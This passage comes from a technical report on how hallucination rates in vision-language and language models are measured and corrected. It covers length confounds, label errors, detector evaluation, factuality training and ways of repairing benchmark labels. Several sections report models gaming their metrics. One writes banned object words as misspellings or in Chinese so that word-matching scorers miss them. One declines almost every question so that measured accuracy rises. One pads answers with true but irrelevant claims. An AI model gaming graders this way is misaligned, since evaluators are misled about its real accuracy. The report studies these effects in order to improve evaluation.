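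Shorter captions have produced apparent gains. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its method with an earlier one called VTI. VTI reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 53% to 36%, but its captions were 18% shorter and its per-object rate was no better than the unmodified model's. The new method reduced the share to 29% with captions that were 9% shorter, and it lowered the per-object rate from 15.3% to 13.6%. Because the per-caption rate fell by 45% and the per-object rate by only 11%, most of the per-caption gain must come from naming fewer objects or from hallucinations being concentrated in fewer captions.

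The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) cut the average caption from 61 words to 30, and the share of labelled objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The method kept its advantage when the researchers gave every method the same maximum length, but its captions were still shorter within each limit. They call a test with fully matched lengths and human ratings the most important missing control.

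Reporting coverage, the share of labelled objects mentioned, helps expose this problem, but coverage depends on the same incomplete labels. If a method stops mentioning a real object that the annotators missed, its hallucination rate falls and its coverage stays the same.

Another check is to divide the number of hallucinated objects by the length of the text. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for LLaVA-1.5. The unmodified model produced about 1.1 hallucinated objects per 100 tokens, and the paper's method also lowered this rate, so shorter output can't fully explain its better CHAIR score. But a model could also lower the rate by adding words that name no objects.

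Wang and Lai compared their own method, CLOSE, with published results for two others, REVERSE and VGD. All three check a caption while the model is writing it and back up when something looks invented. The table shows a mild and a strict setting of each, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the AMBER benchmark.

| Method | Captions with a hallucination | Hallucinated share of objects | Share of listed objects mentioned |
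|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36.4% | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| REVERSE, mild | 30.4% | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, strict | 10.2% | 4.0% | 26.9% |
| VGD, mild | 19.1% | 4.4% | 50.8% |
| VGD, strict | 8.2% | 2.8% | 38.2% |
| CLOSE, mild | 9.6% | 2.2% | 50.3% |
| CLOSE, strict | 1.8% | 0.5% | 35.5% |

REVERSE's strict setting looks excellent in the first column, but the model then mentions only about half as many of the listed objects as before. The three mild settings are better evidence of progress because they reduce hallucinations while keeping coverage within about 1.5 points of the unmodified model's. Those gains can't come from naming fewer of the listed objects.

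Captions can lose real objects with little change in word count. On COCO, the strict setting of CLOSE shortened Qwen3-VL-8B's captions by only 3% but removed 15% of the real objects they mentioned.

### Avoiding the words that the test can see

CLOSE works on one object at a time:

1. When the model first names an object, the program asks the same model a separate question, such as "Is there a bowl in this image?", and records how probable a "yes" is. Asked this way, the models denied 44% to 62% of their own hallucinations.
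2. A small classifier estimates the risk a second time from the model's internal state at that word. It learns from unlabelled images, so it needs no ground truth.
3. The program combines the two estimates, ranks the object against earlier ones and refuses a chosen share of the riskiest, for instance 20% or 35%.
4. If it refuses an object, it deletes the text back to that word or further, bans the word and lets the model continue.

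Models tend to write banned words in another form. In one caption, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote "bowel" after the program had banned "bowl", and "microwaving" after it had banned "microwave". Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a refused object in Chinese in 83 of 1,004 captions until Wang and Lai blocked non-English characters. A script that matches English words would miss the Chinese ones and most misspellings, so the score would improve even though the caption still described the invented object.

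Wang and Lai therefore added a table of alternative wordings that trigger the same ban. In tests on 100 images per model and dataset, 4 to 26 captions mentioned a refused object again in other words without the table, and at most 3 did with it.

The table doesn't help when the model replaces a refused object with another invented object that the program never checks. To measure this, Wang and Lai ran three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 AMBER images. One was unmodified, one used CLOSE with AMBER's official vocabulary, and one used CLOSE with 21,451 concrete nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. The table gives the AI judge's counts, which cover every noun in the captions, whichever list it was on.

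| Version | Hallucinations in the official vocabulary | Hallucinations outside it | Total | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 159 | 153 | 312 | 5,750 |
| CLOSE, official vocabulary | 0 | 210 | 210 | 4,940 |
| CLOSE, wider vocabulary | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4,346 |

With the official vocabulary, the hallucinated share of objects outside it rose from 4.9% to 6.7%. The increase of 57 hallucinations (95% interval 29 to 85) is too large to be chance. A stricter setting can even increase the total number of hallucinations. In a smaller test with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 images, raising the share of objects refused from 30% to 40% increased the total from 29 to 36, because hallucinations outside the vocabulary rose from 25 to 33.

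The wider vocabulary cut the total number of hallucinations by 97% but also removed 24% of the real objects. This is far better than deleting objects indiscriminately, which would have removed only about 24% of the hallucinations and left around 237. In the smaller test, however, no version of CLOSE scored higher than the unmodified model on F1, which combines accuracy with coverage. Losing real objects in exchange for fewer hallucinations might be acceptable to a blind user who relies on captions to cross a street, but not to someone cataloguing photographs.

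The remaining nine may not be the only errors. The judge checked whether things were present, so a caption with the right objects in the wrong colors or positions would pass. CLOSE doesn't address such errors either.

The official score can also understate a real improvement. On the 500 COCO photos from the audit described earlier, the strict setting of CLOSE lowered CHAIR's count of hallucinations for Qwen3-VL-8B from 440 to 137, or by 69%. But 123 of the remaining 137 were miscounts that the audit's text rules removed. With miscounts excluded from both totals, the count fell from 313 to 14, or by 96%. The judge did not mark any of those 14 as absent in both of its passes.

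Miscounts also make differences between methods look smaller. A simpler version of CLOSE that relied only on the yes/no question ended with 143 hallucinations by the official count, compared with 137 for the full version. Without the miscounts, the totals were 21 and 14, so the full version left a third fewer hallucinations.

In absolute numbers, however, the official count exaggerated CLOSE's effect. The count fell by 303, but the number of hallucinations that both passes confirmed fell by only 58. Another 113 of the flags that disappeared were for words that meant something else, such as the "vessel" in "vessel sink", and 24 were for objects that the judge found in the photo. In the "vessel" case, CLOSE presumably asked the model whether there was a boat, got a correct "no" and deleted a harmless word, which CHAIR then counted as one hallucination fewer.

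### Matching the format of the references

When reference answers are short, a grader based on word overlap favors short answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right but answers in long sentences, and the grader rejects 40 of its correct answers. Together with the 30 wrong answers, this gives a measured hallucination rate of 70%. If training then teaches the model to answer in two or three words, the grader may reject only 5 correct answers, and the measured rate falls to 35% although the model has learned no new facts.

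The same weakness distorts tests of hallucination detectors, methods that predict which of a model's outputs are hallucinated. Researchers test a detector by comparing its predictions with labels, which they often produce with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score described earlier. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluates detectors using better labels.

The researchers had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled each answer in two ways. In the first, they counted an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. In the second, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer was correct, and counted both refusals and wrong answers as hallucinations, so these labels measure failure to answer correctly more than fabrication.

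To find out which labels were better, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to represent cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Both methods caught 96% of the answers the reviewers considered wrong, but the reviewers agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's flags, compared with 74% of the judge's. The 40% can't be generalized to ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately favored disputed ones. Across all the answers, 63% of ROUGE's flags for Mistral and 73% for Llama matched the judge's.

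The researchers then scored six detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives four of the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, which comes from Natural Questions.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
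| eRank | How varied the model's internal states are | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | How much internal states differ between ten answers to one question | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning differs between ten answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. Perplexity's score fell by 31%, which the paper reports as 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score instead of the starting score. Guessing already scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

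The scores didn't always fall. For Llama, three of the six detectors scored higher on average with the judge's labels, though the gains varied in size. On TriviaQA, perplexity's score rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

Random labelling mistakes can't explain why ROUGE made Mistral's detectors look so good. Let $f$ be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and $g$ the share of answers labelled correct that are really hallucinated. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, then

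$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (1-f-g)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Mistakes of this kind pull a score towards 0.5. ROUGE's labels were worse than the judge's in the human check but produced higher scores, so ROUGE's mistakes probably coincide with something the detectors respond to.

Answer length is the most likely explanation. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below ROUGE's threshold, whether or not they were right. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector that mainly responds to long answers would therefore agree well with ROUGE. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times without changing their content, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

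Length also did well with the judge's labels. When the prompt included five sample questions and answers, the average length of several answers to a question scored 0.713 for Mistral, better than every detector in the comparison except semantic entropy, at 0.732. For Llama it scored 0.721, behind most of the others. Wrong answers may really be longer, since a model that starts with a mistake often elaborates on it. But Valjakka and colleagues found that AI judges also make more mistakes on long answers, so part of the effect may come from the judge.

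The sample answers in the prompt made the two kinds of labels agree more closely. Llama's average score with eRank was 17% lower under the judge's labels than under ROUGE's without the samples, but only 4% lower with them. The researchers suggest that the samples helped partly by making the answers look more like the references. Kamalloo and colleagues had seen the same effect in InstructGPT's exact-match scores.

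### Five training methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues tested whether published training methods make language models more factual when everyone uses the same model and the same tests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five methods:

- FLAME and FactAlign train on answers that an automatic check has rated by how well evidence supports their claims.
- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.
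- FactGRPO mainly rewards the share of supported claims in long answers.
- FAITH first estimates whether the model knows the answer, then rewards correct answers and appropriate refusals.

The tests were 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA, requests for biographies, and other factual instructions (Alpaca-Fact). VeriScore graded the responses to the last two.

| Version | Claims per biography | Supported, biographies | Supported, Alpaca-Fact | Supported and relevant, Alpaca-Fact |
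|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two of the methods significantly improved on the untrained model, and some made it worse. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

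One exception is FAITH's share of supported claims in biographies, which was significantly higher once irrelevant claims were excluded. But training had cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. FAITH learns from short reference answers, and that format carried over to biographies, where it is useless. The scoring of answers without checkable claims then matters a great deal. Under VeriScore's usual rule, such answers get 0%, and FAITH scores 10% on Alpaca-Fact. Leaving them out raises its score to 78%, above every other score in the table.

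The other exception is a gain of 1.7 points for FactGRPO in biographies, on a measure that combines the share of supported claims with their number. If $S$ is the number of supported claims, the second part is

$$R_K = \min(1, S/K)$$

where $K$ is the typical number of claims across all the models in the comparison. Adding or removing a model can therefore change every other model's score. For the untrained model's biographies, the combined score ranged from 0.44 with $K$ = 5 to 0.33 with $K$ = 29, with identical text. Amatya and colleagues used $K$ = 20. When they raised it to 23 to account for a second run of FactGRPO, that method's gain was no longer significant.

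A model can also pad its answers with true statements. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of FactGRPO said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. Evidence supported nearly all of these claims, so the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. An AI judge's rating of the answer's quality could add at most 0.1.

Irrelevant claims of this kind appeared in about two fifths of the long biographies, including the untrained model's. Excluding them lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. FactGRPO had the highest score on Alpaca-Fact before the exclusion and afterward tied for the lowest among the versions that wrote full answers. The true effect is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic decisions to exclude a claim.

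With KnowRL, a model seemed to know more because it declined more questions. Amatya and colleagues also tested the developers' released version, using the developers' own accuracy measure, which ignores declined questions. On 500 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

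This version made far fewer false statements, about 33 instead of 440, which for many purposes is a real improvement. But the accuracy score wrongly makes it look like a gain in knowledge. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $3p-1$ points for attempting an answer and 1 point for declining, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds. In several of the rebuilt training runs, the model ended up declining almost everything, though this didn't happen in a run that used the paper's preparatory stage and learning rate.

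Changes to the evaluation affected the scores more than any of the methods did. Using a different AI judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels and raised the untrained model's accuracy by 5 points, while the best training method raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The switch from web search to Wikipedia, described earlier, had an even larger effect. Even when the same program ran twice, its two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the responses.

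These results don't prove that the methods never work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on a single small model, and often with less training than in the original paper (about a tenth as much for FactGRPO). They also confirmed one gain that shorter answers can't explain. FactAlign's released version made about as many claims as the model it started from, but with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

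### Label errors that leave a comparison intact

Faulty labels don't always change a study's conclusions. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on captions of 5,000 COCO images, using labels from CHAIR. The study left out the word "orange", which CHAIR often mislabels, but its main conclusions were the same with the word included.

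They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the captions and remove words that didn't refer to objects in the image, such as the "phone" in "phone number". For three of the six models, this removed 10% to 15% of the objects, but the detectors' ranking changed little. Misread words therefore seem to affect these detectors about equally, as the formula for random mistakes would predict.

Claude was given only the captions, so it could not identify missing labels, such as one for a real phone that the annotators had overlooked. Chen and colleagues found that several detectors respond strongly to a word's position in the caption, so missing labels may favor some detectors over others. Position alone reached an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best detector. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the least obvious things first, the two detectors that relied most on position fell almost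 to chance.

Real but unlabelled objects also tend to come late in ordinary captions, so a detector that flags late words would flag many of them, and CHAIR would count those flags as correct. Checking a sample of late flags against the photos would show how much of the detectors' apparent accuracy comes from missing labels.

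## How can the ground truth itself be repaired?

Nobody can list everything that is true of a photograph or a person, but an evaluation only needs reliable judgments about the things it scores. Most repairs therefore limit what is scored or check most carefully where errors are likely. Several also have AI models help write the labels later used to grade those models.

### Complete labels for fewer things

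Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, set out to label more than 1,000 categories of object in COCO's 164,000 photos. Checking every category in every photo would have taken over 164 million decisions, many of them arguable. They built what they call a federated dataset instead, which has two sets of photos for each category $c$:

- In the positive set $P_c$, annotators outlined every instance of the category.
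- In the negative set $N_c$, annotators confirmed that there is none.

The evaluation scores a program on bicycles only in photos that someone checked for bicycles, so a bicycle reported in any other photo doesn't affect the score. The program isn't given the categories that will be scored in each photo, so it has to look for all of them.

Annotators fill the positive sets by visiting each photo repeatedly and naming an object that nobody has marked yet, until they have skipped the photo three times. They do the whole process twice and keep only the categories found both times. Five more annotators then look for further instances of each category. A final check found the outlines complete in 91% of cases. In the remaining cases, which often show crowds, the evaluation ignores extra detections but still penalizes the program for missing outlined objects.

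This would prevent the false alarm about the half-hidden bicycle from the beginning of this report, unless someone had wrongly confirmed that the bicycle was absent. It would also help when categories overlap. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer, so a program that reports a deer would not be penalized if annotators had checked the photo only for toys.

But an invented bicycle also goes uncounted in every photo that annotators didn't check for bicycles. It counts as an error only in the negative set, so a model's measured hallucination rate depends on which photos are in that set, much as POPE scores depend on the choice of "no" questions. Scoring also discards a lot of the evidence in long captions. If a caption names ten categories and annotators checked the photo for only three of them, the other seven mentions don't count.

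The labels are also easy to misuse. *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022), which uses a later version of LVIS with 1,203 categories, warns that some objects have no label and are treated as background. A hallucination test that took a missing label as proof of absence would make this closed-world assumption for 15 times as many categories as COCO has.

### Judging what the models mention

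Researchers who test search engines have long had a similar problem. They need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but a collection may hold a million documents. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) describes the usual solution, called pooling. Evaluators run many search systems, pool the top results from each, and have people judge only those results. They assume that all other documents are irrelevant.

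For captions, evaluators could collect every object that any of a dozen models mentions in a photo and check each one against the photo. That is enough to calculate hallucination rates for those dozen models, because the rate depends only on the objects they mention. But if a later model correctly mentions a bicycle that the others overlooked, nobody will have checked for it, and the closed-world assumption will count it as a hallucination. This error inflates the measured rate most for models that differ most from the original dozen.

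Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a score for search systems, bpref, that ignores documents nobody has judged. It measures how often documents judged irrelevant rank above relevant ones:

$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{n_r}{R}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of documents judged relevant, and the sum runs over those that the system returned. For each one, $n_r$ is the number of documents judged irrelevant and ranked above it, counting only the first $R$ such documents.

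Suppose $R$ is 3 and a system returns seven documents in this order: relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, relevant. The three terms are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so bpref is 0.67. The two unjudged documents don't affect bpref, but the share of relevant documents among the seven is 43% if both are irrelevant and 71% if both are relevant.

Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random, down to 1% of the original number, and found it more robust than the standard scores. But random deletion hurts all systems about equally, whereas a real pool lacks the documents that only a new system finds. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007), in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation*, tried to correct for this by automatically building an unbiased set of judgments from the biased ones. Their method was more accurate than bpref, especially when there were many judgments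 but a strong bias against some systems.

AI judges have made it affordable to repair the ground truth more directly, by judging the documents that each new system adds. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* for 11 search systems on four test collections, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. To measure what a new system would lose without these added judgments, they treated the documents that only one family of systems had found as irrelevant. Repeating this for each family put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order, 18 of them on two of the collections.

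Judging the missing documents removed all 19 errors, but the complete pool presumably defined the correct order, so agreement with human judgments is better evidence. On the main ranking score, the AI-judged pools ordered 78% to 91% of system pairs the same way as the human judgments did, depending on the collection. The pools needed about 650,000 verdicts instead of 1.9 million because the systems' results overlapped heavily.

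Pooling fills gaps but doesn't correct wrong verdicts, and a reused wrong verdict mis-scores every later model that makes the same claim. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejudged one of the collections, its verdicts differed from GPT-4.1's on 27% of the documents, but the two resulting rankings of systems still correlated at 0.89. A hallucination rate would be less robust than a ranking, because a stricter judge raises the rate for every system.

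### Rechecking labels that strong models dispute

A team that already has labels can save effort by rechecking only the suspicious ones. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with a source. Four language models each labelled every example with four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. Where the averaged label differed from the dataset's, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either answer, then discussed their disagreements.

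| Dataset | Kind of text | Labels the models disputed | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The original label was right in more than half of the disputes in every dataset except BEGIN, so replacing labels there with the models' answers would have added more errors than it removed. The models' confidence is useful for choosing which labels to recheck first. When their confidence exceeded 95%, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

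Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models on the old and the corrected labels. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. It had trained on other examples from the same datasets with their original labels, so it had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues suspected the same of large image classifiers.

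Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the procedure itself, because GPT-4 was one of the four models used to choose which labels to recheck. Each label has only two possible values, so every correction changed the group's score on that item from wrong to correct. GPT-4o was not used in the selection and still rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but it is closely related to GPT-4. Where the models had made the same mistake as the original annotator, the wrong label was never rechecked, so the error rates in the table are minimums for these samples.

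### Letting models challenge the labels

Some claims are so hard to check that even experts mislabel them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from long AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. The researchers already knew the correct labels for 143 of these claims. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of those 143 correctly.

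Huang and colleagues then let AI agents dispute the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An agent checks every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence.
3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label and keeps the stronger case.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the agent gets its score on that version.

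The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger agent. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit round and 90.9% after the last. The next table gives the outcomes of the first audit, converted from the published percentages.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
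| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

When the specialists had been right and the agent was wrong, they kept their answer in 19 of 23 cases, so they weren't simply deferring to it. But no labels improved on the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because an agent that shares an error doesn't dispute it. Stronger agents later exposed some of these errors, since only 13 hidden claims still had wrong labels at the end, but an error that all current models share would remain after any number of rounds.

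Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%. The specialists' 60.8% therefore means that they believed many false claims, and the final 90.9% doesn't measure how accurate the labels are for ordinary claims, most of which are supported. A second look may also account for part of the improvement, because nobody reviewed the claims again without an agent's case to consider.

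Letting a model help write the labels that grade it also creates a conflict of interest. The agents in the last two rounds were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker. On the finished benchmark, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and the best competitor, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1%, both using GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher could not dispute any labels, because Huang and colleagues open a new round only for a challenger that does better on the hidden claims than the existing benchmark.

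DeepFact-Eval's lead probably isn't just a product of this arrangement. No competitor beat it on the hidden claims, whose status the researchers had fixed beforehand. SmolAgents was the agent in the first audit but scored only 68.8%, so taking part doesn't guarantee a good result. Still, a fairer test would let every competitor submit objections before scoring.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels could drift towards the tendencies of the models involved. They keep testing each version on hidden claims, and they plan a new expert review whenever changes affect more than about 5% of verdicts. A stricter rule, under which a label changes only if a human and an AI auditor agree, made almost no difference to final accuracy (90.2%).

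The process took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. On the test claims, the initial labelling took 65.5% of the time and the three audits took the rest. Auditing a random half of the disputes would have taken less time, but the final accuracy would have been 85.3%.

### Room for "unknown"

Annotators who have to choose between true and false will sometimes guess. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators a third option, "unknown", when labelling sentences from AI-written captions. This label covers sentences about objects too small to recognize, or about things a photo can't show, such as a smell. The benchmark excludes these sentences from scoring and keeps about 104,000 that are either correct or incorrect.

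The remaining labels seem good. Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentences themselves and agreed with 97% of the labels. An error rate of 3% matters far more for GPT-5, which hallucinated in 6.5% of its sentences, than for the captioning model ShareGPT, which did so in 26.6%.

Leaving out the unknown sentences can distort the rate, as it can with the uncertain objects in OpenCHAIR. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes three ways to handle unjudged search results: count them as irrelevant, drop them, or report a range of possible scores. All three have drawbacks, and a wide range may not show which of two models is better. But publishing the number of unknown items is easy and lets readers work out the range.

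In HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues also asked models to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones and found that they were bad at spotting their own errors. The smaller Llama-4 model reached an AUROC of 0.68 on GPT-4o's captions but only 0.60 on its own. Its captions weren't harder in general, because GPT-5 did better on them (0.78) than on GPT-4o's (0.72). A team that uses a model to find bad labels should therefore choose one unrelated to the models it wants to test.

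### Truth by construction

Evaluators can also create the facts themselves by editing photos, so that they know what changed. In *BEAF* (2024), Moon, Nam and colleagues removed objects from the 500 photos in POPE to produce 1,727 edited photos. One program outlined the object and another filled in the gap. People then sorted the results and repaired those with leftovers such as a shadow or a cat's tail. A model answers the same question about both versions. If the apple has been removed, its answer to "Is there an apple?" should change from yes to no.

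Scoring the two answers as a pair exposes models that say yes to everything. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model from 2023, answered 74.9% of the questions correctly, but it was right both before and after the object was removed in only 24.3% of the pairs. It said yes to 72% of the questions about objects that were no longer there.

Editing doesn't remove every old label, though. Moon and colleagues took their questions from POPE and located the objects with COCO's boxes. If COCO labels a scooter as a motorcycle, a model that correctly denies the motorcycle in both versions of the image fails the pair. If the annotators overlooked a second apple, it may remain after the edit unless someone noticed it during the repairs. Questions about objects that nobody removed keep any errors they had in POPE.

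Generated images avoid the need for old labels, but the generator may not draw what the text describes. For part of HalDec-Bench, five image generators worked from descriptions of three or four sentences, and annotators checked each sentence against the resulting image. Only 34% of the sentences were true of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 91% for the best generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image. The descriptions specified where things were and which way they faced, so generators would match a simple list of objects more often. With descriptions this detailed, a benchmark that treated them as ground truth would start with about one wrong sentence in eleven, even if it used the best generator.

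In text, making a statement false is easier than finding out whether an existing one is true. Most of DeepFact's hidden claims are real sentences with an error inserted. One alteration changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The researchers only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. Questions about invented entities, like Crayton's about nonexistent cities and scientists, need even less checking, because any specific answer is a fabrication unless the name happens to belong to a real person or place. Such a test also needs some real entities, so that a model can't pass by declining to answer every question.

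The main drawback of inserting errors is that they are less realistic, because evaluators insert the ones they can think of. A detector that catches nearly all of these can still miss many of the errors that models actually make. Saito and colleagues compared HalDec-Bench with FOIL, an older set of captions in which a rule creates the mistakes. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.95 on FOIL and between 0.70 and 0.82 on real captions from four models, though some of the gap may be because FOIL's sentences are shorter.

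### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Corrected labels make earlier scores obsolete. In Nahum and colleagues' data, GPT-4 scores 0.81 on the original labels and 0.93 on the corrected ones, while a small model trained for this kind of task scores 0.93 on the original labels and 0.91 on the corrected ones. GPT-4 is therefore far behind on the original labels and slightly ahead on the corrected ones, but comparing its corrected score with the small model's original score would suggest a tie.

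The remedy is to score the older model's saved outputs again. If model A has a published rate on the old labels and a newer model B has one on the new labels, the difference splits into two parts:

$$r_B^{\text{new}} - r_A^{\text{old}} = \left(r_B^{\text{new}} - r_A^{\text{new}}\right) + \left(r_A^{\text{new}} - r_A^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Suppose A's published hallucination rate is 12% on the old labels and B's is 9% on the new ones. If A's old outputs score 8% on the new labels, the correction alone lowered A's rate by 4 points, and B's rate is 1 point higher than A's.

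Huang and colleagues recommend reporting the benchmark version with every result and comparing models either on a frozen version or by rescoring their saved outputs. Rescoring is easy with RePOPE, but SimpleQA Verified dropped most of the original questions, so a fair comparison has to use only the questions both versions share.

Adding verdicts to a pool without changing old ones is less disruptive. If every claim a model made already has a verdict, its hallucination rate stays the same when later models add new claims. But its coverage, the share of known true things it mentioned, falls as the list of those things grows.

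A list of changes should also give the reason for each one, since a new label doesn't always mean the old one was wrong. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, includes the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events and labels it as supported. Huang and colleagues note that earlier research had found no such increase, while newer studies with longer follow-up report a modestly higher risk of cardiovascular disease. A model answer from 2012 that repeated the older finding would have matched the evidence of the time, but scoring it against an updated label would count it as a hallucination.

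All of this requires the original outputs. If nobody saved model A's answers and its developer has since withdrawn the model, the only direct comparison left is to score model B on the old labels, including their errors.

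## How can a rate be corrected from a small audit?

Carefully checking a few hundred statements can show how far off a hallucination rate is, but it may not be enough to rank two models. People check a sample of statements that the evaluation has already scored, and the evaluator uses the scoring errors they find to adjust the rate for all the statements.

Suppose the audit has measured $a$ and $b$, the rates of false alarms and missed fabrications. Solving the earlier formula for the observed rate $r$ gives the true rate:

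$$h = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, published in 1978 for disease screening. In the earlier example, the terse Model A had an observed rate of 11.8% and the detailed Model B had 16.4%. Their false-alarm rates were 2% and 12%, and both had a miss rate of zero. Model A's true rate is therefore (11.8 − 2)/98, or 10%, and Model B's is (16.4 − 12)/88, or 5%, which puts B ahead again.

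The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If both models get the same $a$ and $b$, the formula subtracts the same amount from both rates and divides by the same number, so the gap between them grows but keeps its sign. With the average false-alarm rate of 7% for both, the corrected rates would be 5.2% for A and 10.1% for B.

Fiedler found this problem with two real judges, whose raw verdicts on the biology questions wrongly put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points for one judge and 21.8 for the other. Separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the 95% intervals for the difference were then about 100 points wide, because the formula divides by $1-a-b$, which was so small for Gemma that it magnified every error in the numerator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains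 that the formula fails completely when $1-a-b$ is zero.

A detector's error rate can differ between models for trivial reasons. The automatic detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) looks for invented figures in financial text. In a validation sample, six of its seven false alarms for overt hallucinations involved the base model, which had copied the figures correctly but written them in a currency format that triggered the detector. Applying an average false-alarm rate to every model would correct the base model's hallucination rate too little and the others' too much.

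### How large must the audit be?

So far, we have treated Model B's false-alarm rate of 12% as exact. If it comes from an audit of 200 true statements, 24 of them flagged, its 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to about 16.5%. Putting those two values into the formula gives true rates of 9.6% and 0%. With Model A fixed at 10%, Model B's rate is lower across the whole interval, but by only 0.4 percentage points at one end.

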